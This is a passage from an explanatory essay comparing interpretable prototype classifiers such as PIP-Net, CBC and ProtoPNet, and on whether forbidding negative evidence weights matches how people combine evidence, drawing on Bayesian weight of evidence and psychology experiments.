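| Bare wall | 0 | 0 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |

The bare wall gets 0.40 for lacking a broad beak, whereas PIP-Net would give it 0. A CBC model can still reject the wall with a threshold above 0.40, but absent features now count toward the score.

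The original CBC, from 2019, also allowed a component to abstain, and divided the result by the total weight of the components that did not abstain. Saralajew and colleagues found that this could produce a probability of 1 from almost no evidence. If every reasoning probability shrank to a thousandth of its value, the division would restore the original result. Their version removes the option to abstain, and a component that is irrelevant to a class gets a share near zero.

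Multiplying out the formula gives each d a weight of b × r and each 1 − d a weight of b × (1 − r). None of these weights is negative, and they sum to 1 for each class. CBC is therefore a form of input doubling. Its final layer has no negative weights, like PIP-Net's, but unlike PIP-Net, CBC uses absence as an input and requires the weights to have a fixed total.

### Can a weak match win?

Saralajew and colleagues' main objection to PIP-Net's final layer is that missing total. In a PIP-Net model trained on birds, they found an average weight of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. If each bird had one prototype at these weights, a presence of 0.5 for the blue jay's prototype would give 7.05 points and a presence of 0.8 for the green jay's would give 6.96, so the blue jay would win despite its weaker match. They also show a fish crow that PIP-Net classified as a common raven. A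 feather pattern typical of the crow matched better, but the hooked beak typical of the raven had a larger weight.

PIP-Net's training formula helps explain why the weights are so large. With 200 classes, if all the wrong ones score 0, the right one needs a score of about 42 to reach a probability of 90 percent. A species with four prototypes fully present would therefore need an average weight of more than 10 across them. Under plain softmax, a total score of 7.5 would be enough.

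Non-negativity does not cause the problem, since signed weights can be just as unequal. Unequal weights may not be a fault either, because a hooked beak may be better evidence than a feather pattern and can reasonably be given more points. Normalizing each class's weights to a fixed total only prevents one class from having more points available than another, so it would not prevent the crow's misclassification. If the feather's share is 0.2 for the crow and the beak's share is 0.6 for the raven, a feather match of 0.9 adds 0.18 to the crow's score, while a beak match of 0.5 adds 0.30 to the raven's.

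Saralajew and colleagues tested a model that has the fixed total but can't use absence. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models, all of which use the ConvNeXt backbone.

| Model | Can use absence? | Weights sum to 1? | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | No | No | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| CBC, presence only | No | Yes | 28.6 | 25.3 | 69.5 |
| CBC | Yes | Yes | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |

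CBC's gain over PIP-Net has been attributed to its use of absence as evidence. The comparison supports this only for models whose weights have a fixed total, where using absence raised accuracy on birds by 59 points. Without a fixed total, PIP-Net did well using presence alone. It trailed CBC by 2 to 5 points, but CBC also uses a different loss. The table has no model that uses absence without a fixed total, which would help separate these effects.

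A simple case suggests why the presence-only version did so badly. Suppose species A has parts 1 and 2, and species B has the same parts plus part 3. If each species' weights sum to 1, a photograph of B gives A the maximum score of 1, because it shows both of A's parts, and B can at best tie. PIP-Net can solve this by giving B more points in total. With weights of (1, 1, 0) for A and (0.5, 0.5, 2) for B, A wins 2 to 1 on a photograph of A, and B wins 3 to 2 on a photograph of B. CBC can solve it by requiring part 3 to be absent in A. The unequal totals that Saralajew and colleagues criticize can therefore partly substitute for negative evidence, and a model with neither unequal totals nor negative evidence is badly limited. Training may also have contributed, since they report that CBC is sensitive to how it is initialized.

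The same pattern appeared, less strongly, in small models without a backbone that classified handwritten digits. A model with unrestricted weights reached 92.2 percent accuracy, one that used only presence as evidence, with weights adding to a fixed total, reached 77.3 percent, and CBC reached 87.4 percent. Using absence as evidence too therefore recovered about ten of the fifteen points lost.

Saralajew and colleagues also object that the network computing the similarities remains opaque, but this applies to their own CBC as much as to PIP-Net. They add that interpreting CBC's components takes expert knowledge, and that the interpretation may depend heavily on what the user expects to see.

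### Comparisons by other researchers

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same ResNet backbone and the same coarse grid of 7 × 7 patches. They started the weights connecting ProtoPNet's prototypes to other classes at 0 instead of −0.5, because otherwise they could not make the weights sparse. The table gives accuracy in percent and, for the two models that allow negative weights, the number of negative weights per 100 positive ones.

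| Data | ProtoPNet | Negative weights | ProtoPool | Negative weights | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.2 | 25 | 67.3 | 54 | 74.0 |
| Cars | 82.6 | 10 | 83.3 | 11 | 85.8 |
| Animals against new backgrounds | 90.0 | 46 | 89.9 | 4 | 91.4 |
| Visible attributes of animals | 43.9 | 95 | 46.3 | 24 | 62.4 |

ProtoPNet learned negative weights even though it started with none. In the last task, where an image can have many labels, it ended with almost as many negative weights as positive ones. A penalty and a start without negative weights are evidently not enough to prevent subtraction. PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four data sets, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude that its hard constraint does not harm performance. Their results show that a constrained model can compete, but PIP-Net might have been even more accurate without the constraint.

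They also measure interpretability by the ratio of negative to positive weights, where lower is better, because they hold that decisions should rest on parts that are present, not on parts that are absent. PIP-Net scores perfectly on this measure by design. But a negative weight on a prototype takes effect when the prototype is present, so they are confusing the two kinds of negative evidence.

Results on other measures were mixed. PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable under added noise, blur and color changes, but ProtoPNet's overlapped less with the background. This may be because each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to a single species, while PIP-Net shares prototypes between classes, which often have backgrounds in common.

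The ranking also depends on how researchers train the models. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses several of the same measures and again puts PIP-Net ahead on birds. But in *Beyond L₂* (2026), Soria, Grastien and colleagues found ProtoPNet slightly ahead.

| Comparison on 200 bird species | ProtoPNet (%) | PIP-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues, ResNet version of PIP-Net | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| Schlinge and colleagues | 70.2 | 74.0 |
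| *ProtoMask* | 68.6 | 74.4 |
| Soria and colleagues | 83.9 | 82.7 |

ProtoPNet's accuracy varies by 15 points across these comparisons, while the two models never differ by more than 6 points within a single comparison. In Soria and colleagues' tests, ProtoPNet also led by 2.3 points on flowers and 0.6 on pets. The benchmarks therefore do not consistently show that banning negative weights raises or lowers accuracy.

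### Medical images

In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) applied PIP-Net, ProtoPNet and an extension of ProtoPNet to three collections of mammograms. Three of PIP-Net's designers are among the authors. The prototype models classified the images about as well as ordinary networks and were better at finding the suspicious areas.

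Pathak and colleagues then checked the prototypes against radiologists' annotations. They asked, for example, how many prototypes matched a suspicious area (relevance), whether each one stood for a single kind of abnormality (purity), and how many kinds the model covered (variety). A prototype that responds to both masses and calcifications has no clear name, so a doctor can't tell what its points are for. They judged the prototypes not yet good enough on all three measures, and in their view a model with poor prototypes is no better than a black box.

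ProtoPNet and PIP-Net had more trouble with chest X-rays. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) trained both models on 223,414 images with 14 possible labels, using the designers' default settings. ProtoPNet stayed close to chance, and PIP-Net made meaningful predictions for only a few labels. The models might have worked with better settings, as PIP-Net did in Schlinge and colleagues' task with many labels.

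Yes-or-no labels pose a problem for a model that only adds points. If each score goes through its own sigmoid, a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a model with non-negative scores and no negative bias can't predict a lower probability. Schlinge and colleagues avoided sigmoid-based losses because these losses encourage negative weights for labels that don't apply. They used a loss that only requires the correct labels to score higher than the others.

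Wienholt and colleagues' model is additive but allows negative scores. It cuts each X-ray into 64 squares, scores every square separately with the same network and averages the results. A score of +6.4 for fluid around the lungs raises the average by 0.1, and a score of −6.4 lowers it by the same amount. A map of the squares shows evidence for a diagnosis in red and evidence against it in blue.

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.907 at separating patients with and without a finding, over ten findings. An ordinary network with the same backbone scored 0.908. Over all 14 labels, the model scored 0.902 and the ordinary network 0.911. Pneumonia was the main exception to these similar scores. In 48.5 percent of cases, the point the model marked most strongly fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 37.6 percent for Grad-CAM, a standard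 explanation method, and 81.4 percent for a radiologist.

In this task, the model lost little accuracy by adding up separate pieces of evidence, even though it could not combine information from distant parts of the image. This supports additivity, but it is not evidence for forbidding negative contributions, because squares can count against a diagnosis.

### Guaranteed explanations

Soria and colleagues use PIP-Net's sparse non-negative weights to find a set of presence scores that guarantees a decision. The few prototypes that PIP-Net displays for a decision do not guarantee it, because another prototype might have supported a rival class.

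In the earlier example, class A won with 9.6 points. The method first includes in the explanation every prototype with a positive weight for A, which fixes A's score exactly. It then assumes that all other prototypes are fully present. Under that assumption, class B could reach 6 + 5 = 11 points and class C could reach 7, so B could still win. The method therefore adds to the explanation the presence score that lowers B's maximum the most. Adding prototype 6 would change nothing because it is in fact fully present, but adding prototype 2, which is absent, lowers B's maximum to 5. The guaranteed explanation consists of prototypes 1, 4 and 5 at their measured values and the absence of prototype 2, so explaining why A beat B requires mentioning a missing prototype even though the model only adds points.

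Soria and colleagues compared this method with one that lists prototypes from the most to the least active until the decision is certain. TesNet, another descendant of ProtoPNet, uses a different measure of similarity. The table shows the average number of prototypes in an explanation.

| Data | PIP-Net, sparse weights | PIP-Net, most active first | ProtoPNet, most active first | TesNet, most active first |
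|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 kinds of flowers | 103 | 135 | 199 | 295 |
| 37 breeds of pets | 30 | 131 | 99 | about 16 |
| 200 bird species | about 216 | 18 | 314 | 58 |

They conclude that models with sparse, non-negative final layers are inherently better suited to formal guarantees. The method was also fast on flowers and pets, taking less than a tenth of a second per image. But TesNet's explanations were shorter on pets, and on birds the method that uses the sparse weights produced explanations twelve times as long as the simpler method's.

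The length of these explanations is close to the number of classes in all three data sets, as expected if the method must show, for nearly every rival class, that some important prototype is missing. The sparsity of the weights also matters more here than their sign. The method could handle a negative weight by assuming that the prototype is absent instead of fully present, but with dense weights its starting set would already include almost every prototype.

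## How people combine evidence

Designers who forbid negative weights often appeal to the way people think. They may be describing how people reach judgements, setting a standard for how people should reach them, or guessing which explanations people find easy to follow. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. Under certain conditions, adding up evidence is correct according to probability theory, but some of the amounts added are negative. People seem to add evidence in some tasks, average it in others, and sometimes neglect evidence against their choice.

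### The rule for independent evidence

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds by

P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if the hypothesis is false).

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good defines the *weight of evidence* as the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the final log-odds are the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence. The weight is negative if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is false. Good compares positive and negative weights to weights in the two pans of the scales of justice.

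Adding the weights of several pieces of evidence is correct if the pieces are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Otherwise the sum may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a birdwatcher thinks a bird is equally likely to belong to species A or B and observes three independent features. The calculation for A, using base-2 logarithms, is as follows.

| Evidence | Weight | Total so far | Probability of A |
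|---|---|---|---|
| Crown pattern, 4 times as common in A | +2 | 2 | 80% |
| Bill color, twice as common in A | +1 | 3 | 89% |
| Wing bar, 2.8 times as common in B | −1.5 | 1.5 | 74% |

Ignoring the wing bar would leave the probability at 89 percent. The order of the evidence does not affect the final probability. If the birdwatcher saw the wing bar first, the probability would fall from 50 to 26 percent, then rise to 59 and finally to 74 percent.

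Some negative weights are unavoidable. Good considers a die that may be loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six multiplies the odds of loading by 2, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. Turing discovered that the average factor in favor of a false hypothesis is always 1. If the die is fair, for example, the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. An observation can therefore support a hypothesis only if a different result would have counted against it, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.

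An additive-only model can sometimes follow this rule by moving the negative values into its bias. In decibans, a six is worth about +3 and any other number about −1. After 12 rolls with s sixes, the total is 3s − (12 − s) = 4s − 12, so the model needs only a weight of 4 for each six and a bias of −12. The same rearrangement works for any independent yes-or-no features whose presence favors the hypothesis.

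The bias in effect deducts points in advance for every absent feature, which causes errors when a feature cannot be observed. If a branch hides the bird's wing, the correct weight for the wing is 0, but a model that records only visible features treats the wing pattern as absent.

Evidence can also support a hypothesis by undermining its rivals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes as central to Bayesian reasoning. If a bird must belong to one of three species, ruling out two identifies it, even if nobody has seen a feature typical of the third.

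### Predicting with equal weights

Simple addition can also predict well when nobody knows the correct weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared people's predictions with those of formulas that put all cues (pieces of information such as test scores) on the same scale and added them with equal weights. The table shows how closely predictions correlated with outcomes. For the last column, researchers fitted the weights to some cases and tested them on others.

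| Prediction | People | Random weights, correct signs | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights with the correct signs did better than people. Equal weights beat fitted weights on two of the three tasks. In *Unit Weighting Schemes for Decision Making*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) analyzed when this happens. Equal weights need no fitting, so they avoid the unreliability of weights fitted to small samples.

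The exact size of a weight often matters little. Suppose two uncorrelated cues have the same spread, and their best weights are 2 and 1. Predictions with weights of 1 and 1 have a correlation of 0.95 with the best predictions, but changing the second weight to −1 lowers the correlation to 0.32.

Someone therefore has to decide whether each cue counts for or against the outcome. Dawes describes a formula for marital happiness that subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Among 30 happy couples, only two argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. A designer could remove the minus sign by replacing arguments with their absence, as in input doubling, but arguments would still count as evidence against happiness.

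When each cue is coded so that higher values predict higher outcomes, an equal-weight formula is an additive-only model, apart from a constant. Its success supports using non-negative weights for prediction, but does not show that people reason this way, since the people in Dawes's comparison predicted less accurately than the formulas.

Psychologists have also fitted linear formulas to people's own judgements. These formulas often fit well, but that does not prove that people add. Suppose an employer hires only applicants who have both a degree and experience. If half the applicants have a degree and half have experience, independently of each other, the number of these qualifications an applicant has would correlate at 0.82 with the employer's decisions, even though the employer does not add them up.

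### Learning from what is missing

People often learn more slowly from a missing feature than from a present one. Psychologists call this the *feature-positive effect*, and Jenkins and Sainsbury first described it in pigeons in 1969. In *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, Rassin (2023) recounts the best-known experiment with people, by Newman and colleagues in 1980. Participants saw cards with four symbols, guessed whether each card was "good", and then learned the answer. They needed 17.8 cards on average to discover the rule when a triangle made a card good, and 62.9 when the absence of a triangle did.

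An additive-only model that scores how good a card is from the symbols present needs only one positive weight for the first rule. It can represent the second rule only indirectly, by relying on the fact that every card has four symbols, so a triangle takes the place of another symbol. If the triangle has a weight of 0 and every other symbol has a weight of 1, cards without a triangle score 4 and cards with a triangle score at most 3. This would not work if the number of symbols varied freely, because adding a triangle can't lower a card's score. If the model also receives the absence of each symbol as an input, it needs only one positive weight for either rule. People can also learn both rules, but they take longer to learn the second.

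This experiment does not separate the two kinds of negative evidence. "A card without a triangle is good" is the same rule as "a triangle makes a card bad", so participants could have learned it from either the absence or the presence of a triangle, yet they still had trouble.

Later studies found the effect again, but it was often smaller. In 1982, Richardson and Massel gave the same people both kinds of rule, and the participants needed 39 trials for a present feature and 59 for an absent one. Rassin gave 82 students ten puzzles in which they had to work out which symbol predicted a cat. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five puzzles based on presence and 2.52 of the five based on absence. Only 40 percent of the students did better with presence, and 20 percent did better with absence. The difference may have been small because each page showed all the examples at once, so students did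 not have to remember which symbols had appeared before.

The effect also depends on what people are looking for. *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014) found that telling people the answer might lie in something missing reduced the effect. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) reports that people notice missing information in data displays when a prompt makes them think about what to expect. Researchers at Radboud University suspect that the effect also influences decisions about vaccines, because people remember side effects more clearly than the fact that nothing bad happened.

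The absence of a feature can be stronger evidence than its presence. Suppose 95 percent of photographs of species A show a wing bar, compared with 50 percent for species B. Seeing the bar adds log₂(0.95/0.5) = 0.9 to the log-odds of A, but a clear view of a wing without one subtracts 3.3. If the figures were 10 and 5 percent, the bar would add 1 and its absence would subtract only 0.08. People should therefore pay more attention to an absence when they had good reason to expect the feature.

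In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) report two experiments in which people decided whether something missing from the data was a coincidence or part of a pattern. Participants' answers depended on how surprising the absence was, in line with a simple Bayesian model. Saralajew and colleagues cite this work in support of classifiers that use absence as evidence. An additive-only model can imitate such judgements only if a designer supplies the absence as an input or sets the bias to account for it.

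Hsu and colleagues asked people to interpret an absence that was relevant to the question, whereas Newman's participants had to discover which of many possible absences mattered. This may explain why people reasoned well in the first experiment and struggled in the second.

### Confidence after a choice

Experiments on confidence provide some of the best-known evidence that people neglect what counts against their choice. In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) showed people a cloud of moving dots for 0.7 seconds. Participants judged whether the dots were moving up or down overall, then rated their confidence. Because the motion fluctuated at random, the researchers could measure how small differences in upward and downward motion affected the answers.

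More motion in the chosen direction and less motion in the other affected people's choices about equally, but their confidence depended mainly on motion in the chosen direction. A second experiment, in which people compared the brightness of flickering bars, gave the same result. The evidence was fairly weak, however, because in the motion experiment the two influences on confidence differed significantly only in a one-sided test.

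In *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017) looked for the same pattern in six epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients judged whether blurred pictures showed faces or houses and were right 81 percent of the time. A program used the recordings to estimate the evidence for a face and for a house on each trial. The difference between the two predicted the patients' choices better than the evidence for the chosen answer alone. Including the evidence against the choice did not improve predictions of their confidence.

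Suppose the evidence in one picture is 6 for a face and 5 for a house, and in another it is 4 for a face and 1 for a house. A person who compares the two amounts would choose "face" both times and should be surer about the second picture, where the lead is 3 instead of 1. Someone whose confidence depended only on the evidence for the chosen answer would be surer about the first, where that evidence is 6 instead of 4.

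An additive-only classifier with a score for each class shows the same bias if it picks the class with the highest score and reports that score as its confidence. It would be more confident about the picture it was more likely to get wrong. This bias is the closest match between such models and the psychological findings.

If people underweight contrary evidence, strengthening both sides should make them more confident without making them more accurate. Let c be the evidence for the choice and u the evidence against it. If confidence gives them weights of a and −b, then

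ac − bu = ½(a + b)(c − u) + ½(a − b)(c + u).

When a is larger than b, confidence rises with the total c + u as well as with the difference. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy* reports this pattern in 15 people, who were more confident but no more accurate when the evidence on both sides was stronger. Rahnev (2026) reviews dozens of similar results in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*.

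But Rahnev argues that most of the evidence does not support the idea that people ignore one side. One alternative is that people fail to notice when their impressions become noisier. Suppose people weigh both sides equally and report high confidence when either answer leads by more than 2. If the correct answer leads by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, they report high confidence in 16 percent of trials. Doubling both the average and the standard deviation leaves accuracy at 84 percent but raises the share of confident trials to 52 percent.

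Rahnev also describes a test that the positive-only explanation fails. Participants judge which of two circles contains more dots. Comparing 100 dots with 99 is harder than comparing 100 with 80, and people are less confident when they do it. If confidence depended only on the winning circle, people would be more confident in the harder comparison, because 99 dots are more likely than 80 to produce a strong impression. In Rahnev's simulation, this rule gave high confidence in 43 percent of the hard trials and 27 percent of the easy ones. A rule based on the difference between the circles gave 48 and 64 percent, so confidence was lower in the hard trials, as it is in people. Rahnev and Shekhar had earlier compared 13 models, and the positive-only model ranked 12th, 11th and 2nd in three experiments.

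*Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* (Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2023) replicated the original bias when people chose between two stimuli. It also showed that simulated observers who reason correctly from noisy impressions can show the same bias, for example if stronger signals are noisier.

When participants instead had to say whether any signal was present, the bias reversed. They were more confident that they had seen a signal if one of two places was unusually dark, so they were still subtracting. An additive-only model would have suited this task well, because brightness in either place should have counted in favor of a signal.

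Which evidence counts as positive also depends on the question. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, people compared two groups of dots. A larger total number of dots raised their confidence when they had to find the group with more dots and lowered it when they had to find the group with fewer. A model with fixed non-negative weights on the number of dots can't reverse the effect of the total in this way without an extra input for the absence of dots.

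Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, found the opposite of the original bias in nine combined data sets with 176 participants. On each trial, people saw eight colored shapes, judged whether their average color was closer to red or blue, and rated their confidence. When the display was mostly red, confidence depended more on how blue the bluest shapes were than on how red the reddest ones were.

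Boldt and colleagues explain this with a model that squeezes extreme colors together before averaging. On a color scale from −0.5 for blue to 0.5 for red, a value C becomes

E = −1 + 2/(1 + e^(−C/d)),

where a smaller d squeezes the extremes more. With d = 0.1, a red shape that changes from 0.3 to 0.4 raises E by only 0.06, while a slightly blue one that changes from −0.05 to −0.15 lowers it by 0.39. The shapes that conflict with the overall color tend to lie closer to the boundary between red and blue, so changes in them have more effect. Boldt and colleagues tested this in another 32 people by moving the boundary. As predicted, this changed which parts of identical purple displays influenced confidence most.

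People may appear to neglect negative evidence in some tasks and overweight it in others because the tasks define it differently. When the choice is between a face and a house, a picture can contain strong evidence for both, but when the choice is between red and blue, a shape that becomes redder also becomes less blue.

### When favorable evidence lowers a judgement

In an additive-only model, a favorable feature never lowers the score. People's judgements don't always follow this rule. In *Averaging Versus Adding as a Stimulus-Combination Rule in Impression Formation*, Anderson (1965) asked people to rate how likeable someone would be, based on a list of traits. Two very favorable traits produced an average rating of 73. Adding two mildly favorable traits lowered it to 71. Similarly, adding two mildly unfavorable traits to two very unfavorable ones raised the rating from 24 to 26.

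This suggests that people average traits instead of adding them. But a simple average can't explain why four very favorable traits produced a higher rating than two. Anderson therefore included an initial impression in the average. Suppose the initial impression is 50, a very favorable trait is worth 80, a mildly favorable one 60, and all have equal weight.

| Traits | Average with the initial impression | Rating |
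|---|---|---|
| Two very favorable | (50 + 80 + 80) / 3 | 70 |
| Four very favorable | (50 + 4 × 80) / 5 | 74 |
| Two very and two mildly favorable | (50 + 2 × 80 + 2 × 60) / 5 | 66 |

All the values and weights in these averages are positive. The rating falls because each additional trait also increases the denominator. A new trait moves the impression towards its own value, so it lowers any impression above that value.

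In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) found a similar effect with dinnerware. People offered about $33 for a set of 24 intact pieces, while others offered about $23 for a set that included the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. When people saw both sets side by side, they offered slightly more for the larger one. A model that gave points for intact pieces and none for broken ones would always score the larger set higher, but people valued it more only when they could compare the two. Vonasch and colleagues described their 2023 replication of Hsee's experiments as mostly successful.

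Irrelevant information can weaken a judgement too. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named this the *dilution effect* in 1981. In a later experiment by Zukier, people expected better grades from a student who studied 31 hours a week than from one who studied just as long but was also described with irrelevant facts, such as how often he visited his grandparents. In an additive-only model, an irrelevant fact has a weight of 0 and changes nothing. If people average the evidence instead, an irrelevant fact can pull a high estimate down. In the earlier bird example, averaging weights of +2 and 0 would give 1, while adding them gives 2.

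Participants may also assume that researchers mention only relevant facts. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger tested this in 1996 by telling some people that the information might be irrelevant. The effect then disappeared among those who expected to have to justify their judgements, but not among the others, so this assumption can explain only part of the effect.

Even evidence that people recognize as favorable can make a conclusion seem less likely. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011), in *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, asked people to predict the results of public policies. Those who read about a weak cause of a good result thought the result less likely than those who read about no cause did, although people judged the cause to be supportive when asked about it separately. Fernbach and colleagues think that mentioning a weak cause makes people forget about other possible causes. Given the same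 weak cause, an additive-only model would raise its score slightly or leave it unchanged.

There may also be a good reason to respond this way. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) point out that someone who wants to persuade us usually presents their best argument. If that argument is weak, they probably have no better one, and listeners can treat this as evidence against the claim. This account predicts that weak arguments backfire only when listeners expect the speaker to try to persuade them, and the experiments in the paper supported it. But Fernbach and colleagues designed one experiment to rule out this inference and still found the effect, so it probably has more than one cause.

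### The order in which evidence arrives

People's judgements often depend on the order in which they receive evidence, whereas a sum is the same in any order, whatever the signs of its terms. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed a model in which people adjust their belief after each piece of evidence, by an amount that depends on how strong the belief already is. In a simple version, favorable evidence moves the belief part of the way to 1, and unfavorable evidence moves it part of the way to 0.

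Suppose a person's belief in a claim starts at 0.5, and they receive one piece of evidence for it and one against it, each with a strength of 0.4. If the favorable piece comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 and then falls to 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.42. In the reverse order, it falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. The later piece has more influence in both cases, but Hogarth and Einhorn predict that earlier evidence counts more in short, simple series that people judge only at the end.

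Earlier evidence can also change how people treat later evidence. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) measured brain activity while people received further evidence after making a decision. When people were highly confident, their brains processed confirming evidence more strongly and no longer processed contrary evidence. This resembles ignoring negative evidence more closely than the results on order do, but it happens only after a person has decided, whereas an additive-only model ignores contrary evidence from the start, whatever its current score.

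A clear example of signed addition comes from monkeys. Yang and Shadlen (2007), in *Probabilistic Reasoning by Neurons*, trained two monkeys to choose between a red and a green target after seeing four shapes in sequence. Each shape had a fixed weight, positive if it favored red and negative if it favored green. The sum of the weights was the base-10 log-odds that the red target would bring a reward. For example, shapes worth +0.9, −0.5, +0.3 and −0.3 add up to 0.4, which gives red a 72 percent chance of being rewarded.

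The monkeys' choices followed the combined weights. Neurons in one brain area became more active when a shape appeared that favored the target those neurons represented, and less active when it favored the other. The monkeys could have made the same choices by keeping a separate total for each target, without negative weights, and choosing the higher. The neural activity is stronger evidence of subtraction than the choices are, because a single cell's activity fell as contrary evidence arrived.

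People and animals may be able to use both averaging and signed addition, depending on the task. Yang and Shadlen's monkeys practiced for a long time with shapes whose meaning never changed, while Anderson's participants had to make up their own scale for traits.

### Reasons for and against

Some philosophers compare reasons for a belief to physical forces, which combine by addition but can push in opposite directions. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, turn this idea into a way of interpreting networks. They describe each unit by a list of its activations in different situations and combine units by adding their lists. They then use a list to calculate how strongly a unit counts for or against a statement such as "the image shows a 3". This strength is half the change in the statement's log-odds, and therefore half of Good's weight of evidence.

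In a network for handwritten digits, the output unit for each digit strongly favored that digit, and the other output units strongly opposed it. Adding the same constant to every number in a unit's list would not change these strengths, as with the softmax weights described earlier, so a list with no negative numbers can still represent a reason against something.

People have long canceled opposing reasons against each other when making decisions. In a 1772 letter, Benjamin Franklin advised the chemist Joseph Priestley to write the arguments for and against a choice in two columns, then cross out arguments that balanced each other. If one argument in favor was as strong as two against, he would cross out all three. Cancellation makes a signed score hard to read, but Franklin could use it to simplify a decision because he saw each argument before crossing it out.

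Whether people find a sum easy to follow is a separate question from whether they reason by adding. I. J. Good conjectures that juries, detectives and doctors will eventually express their judgements as weights of evidence, and that with some training, some people would find adding weights easier than multiplying odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide to the same method, also suggests that addition fits people's intuitions about the strength of evidence more easily than multiplication does. Both are discussing sums that include negative weights.

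Research on language suggests that people find absence harder to follow than subtraction. In a 1972 experiment by Clark and Chase, people took longer to check a sentence such as "the star isn't above the plus" against a picture than to check one without a negation. The explanation "wing bar: −2" refers to something visible in the photograph. After input doubling, the same evidence becomes "no wing bar: +2", which removes the minus sign but means the reader has to check for something that isn't there.

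## Do people understand and use additive-only models better?

Psychology can suggest how people weigh evidence, but only experiments in which people work with models can show whether non-negative weights help them. None of the experiments below varies only the signs of the weights, though one from 1999 comes close. The others are mainly about linearity, the number of features or the clarity of learned concepts.

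### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give all participants the same task and equally accurate models. Half would see a model with non-negative weights and half a model with mixed signs. Both models would have the same number of nonzero weights, because forbidding negative weights usually removes features too, and the benefit of a shorter model could be mistaken for a benefit of non-negative weights. A second pair of longer models would show whether signs matter more when there are more terms to add.

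An experimenter can match the models exactly by showing one model in two ways. Input doubling turns "wing bar: −2" into "no wing bar: +2", and every score stays the same once the bias is adjusted. This would isolate the effect of the minus sign, but it would also make one group check for something absent. Testing the constraint as designers use it would require two separately trained models of equal accuracy and length.

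Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, favor two demanding measures: *forward simulation*, in which people predict the model's output for a given input, and *counterfactual simulation*, in which they work out how an input would have to change to alter the output. A direct test should also measure whether people notice the model's mistakes and whether they make better decisions with the model than without it. Preference is easiest to measure, but people can like an explanation they misread.

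The output scale may also affect how well people understand a model. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) includes a questionnaire about two related types of model. In one example, the first model's output falls from 0.500 to 0.384 and then to 0.267, in almost equal steps, while the second's falls to 0.353 and then to 0.230, in less even steps. Someone who misjudges the second model may have understood its weights but missed that its output follows a curve.

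### A preference for expected signs

Pazzani and Bay (1999) came closest to a direct test in *The Independent Sign Bias*. They fitted equations to predict the salaries of 270 baseball players from eight performance statistics. Ordinary regression gave negative weights to batting average, doubles and triples, although each of these alone goes with higher pay. One more triple, with the other statistics unchanged, lowered the predicted salary by $39,000.

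To fix this, Pazzani and Bay required each weight to have the sign it would have if its variable were the only predictor. All eight statistics are positive predictors on their own, so here the rule amounts to requiring non-negative weights. They then showed 15 equations, three from each of five methods, to 47 students who knew baseball. The students rated, from −3 to +3, how willing they would be to use each equation to make a rough estimate of a salary.

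The table shows the variables and negative weights from the equation fitted to all the players, but the students saw equations fitted to random subsets of them. The error is the average squared error on players left out of the fitting, with salaries in thousands of dollars.

| Method | Variables | Negative weights | Error | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 8 | 3 | 874,000 | −0.82 |
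| The same, signs constrained | 6 | 0 | 855,000 | 0.60 |
| Average of eight one-variable equations | 8 | 0 | 966,000 | 0.85 |
| Stepwise selection of variables | 3 | 1 | 837,000 | −1.09 |
| The same, signs constrained | 2 | 0 | 833,000 | −0.11 |

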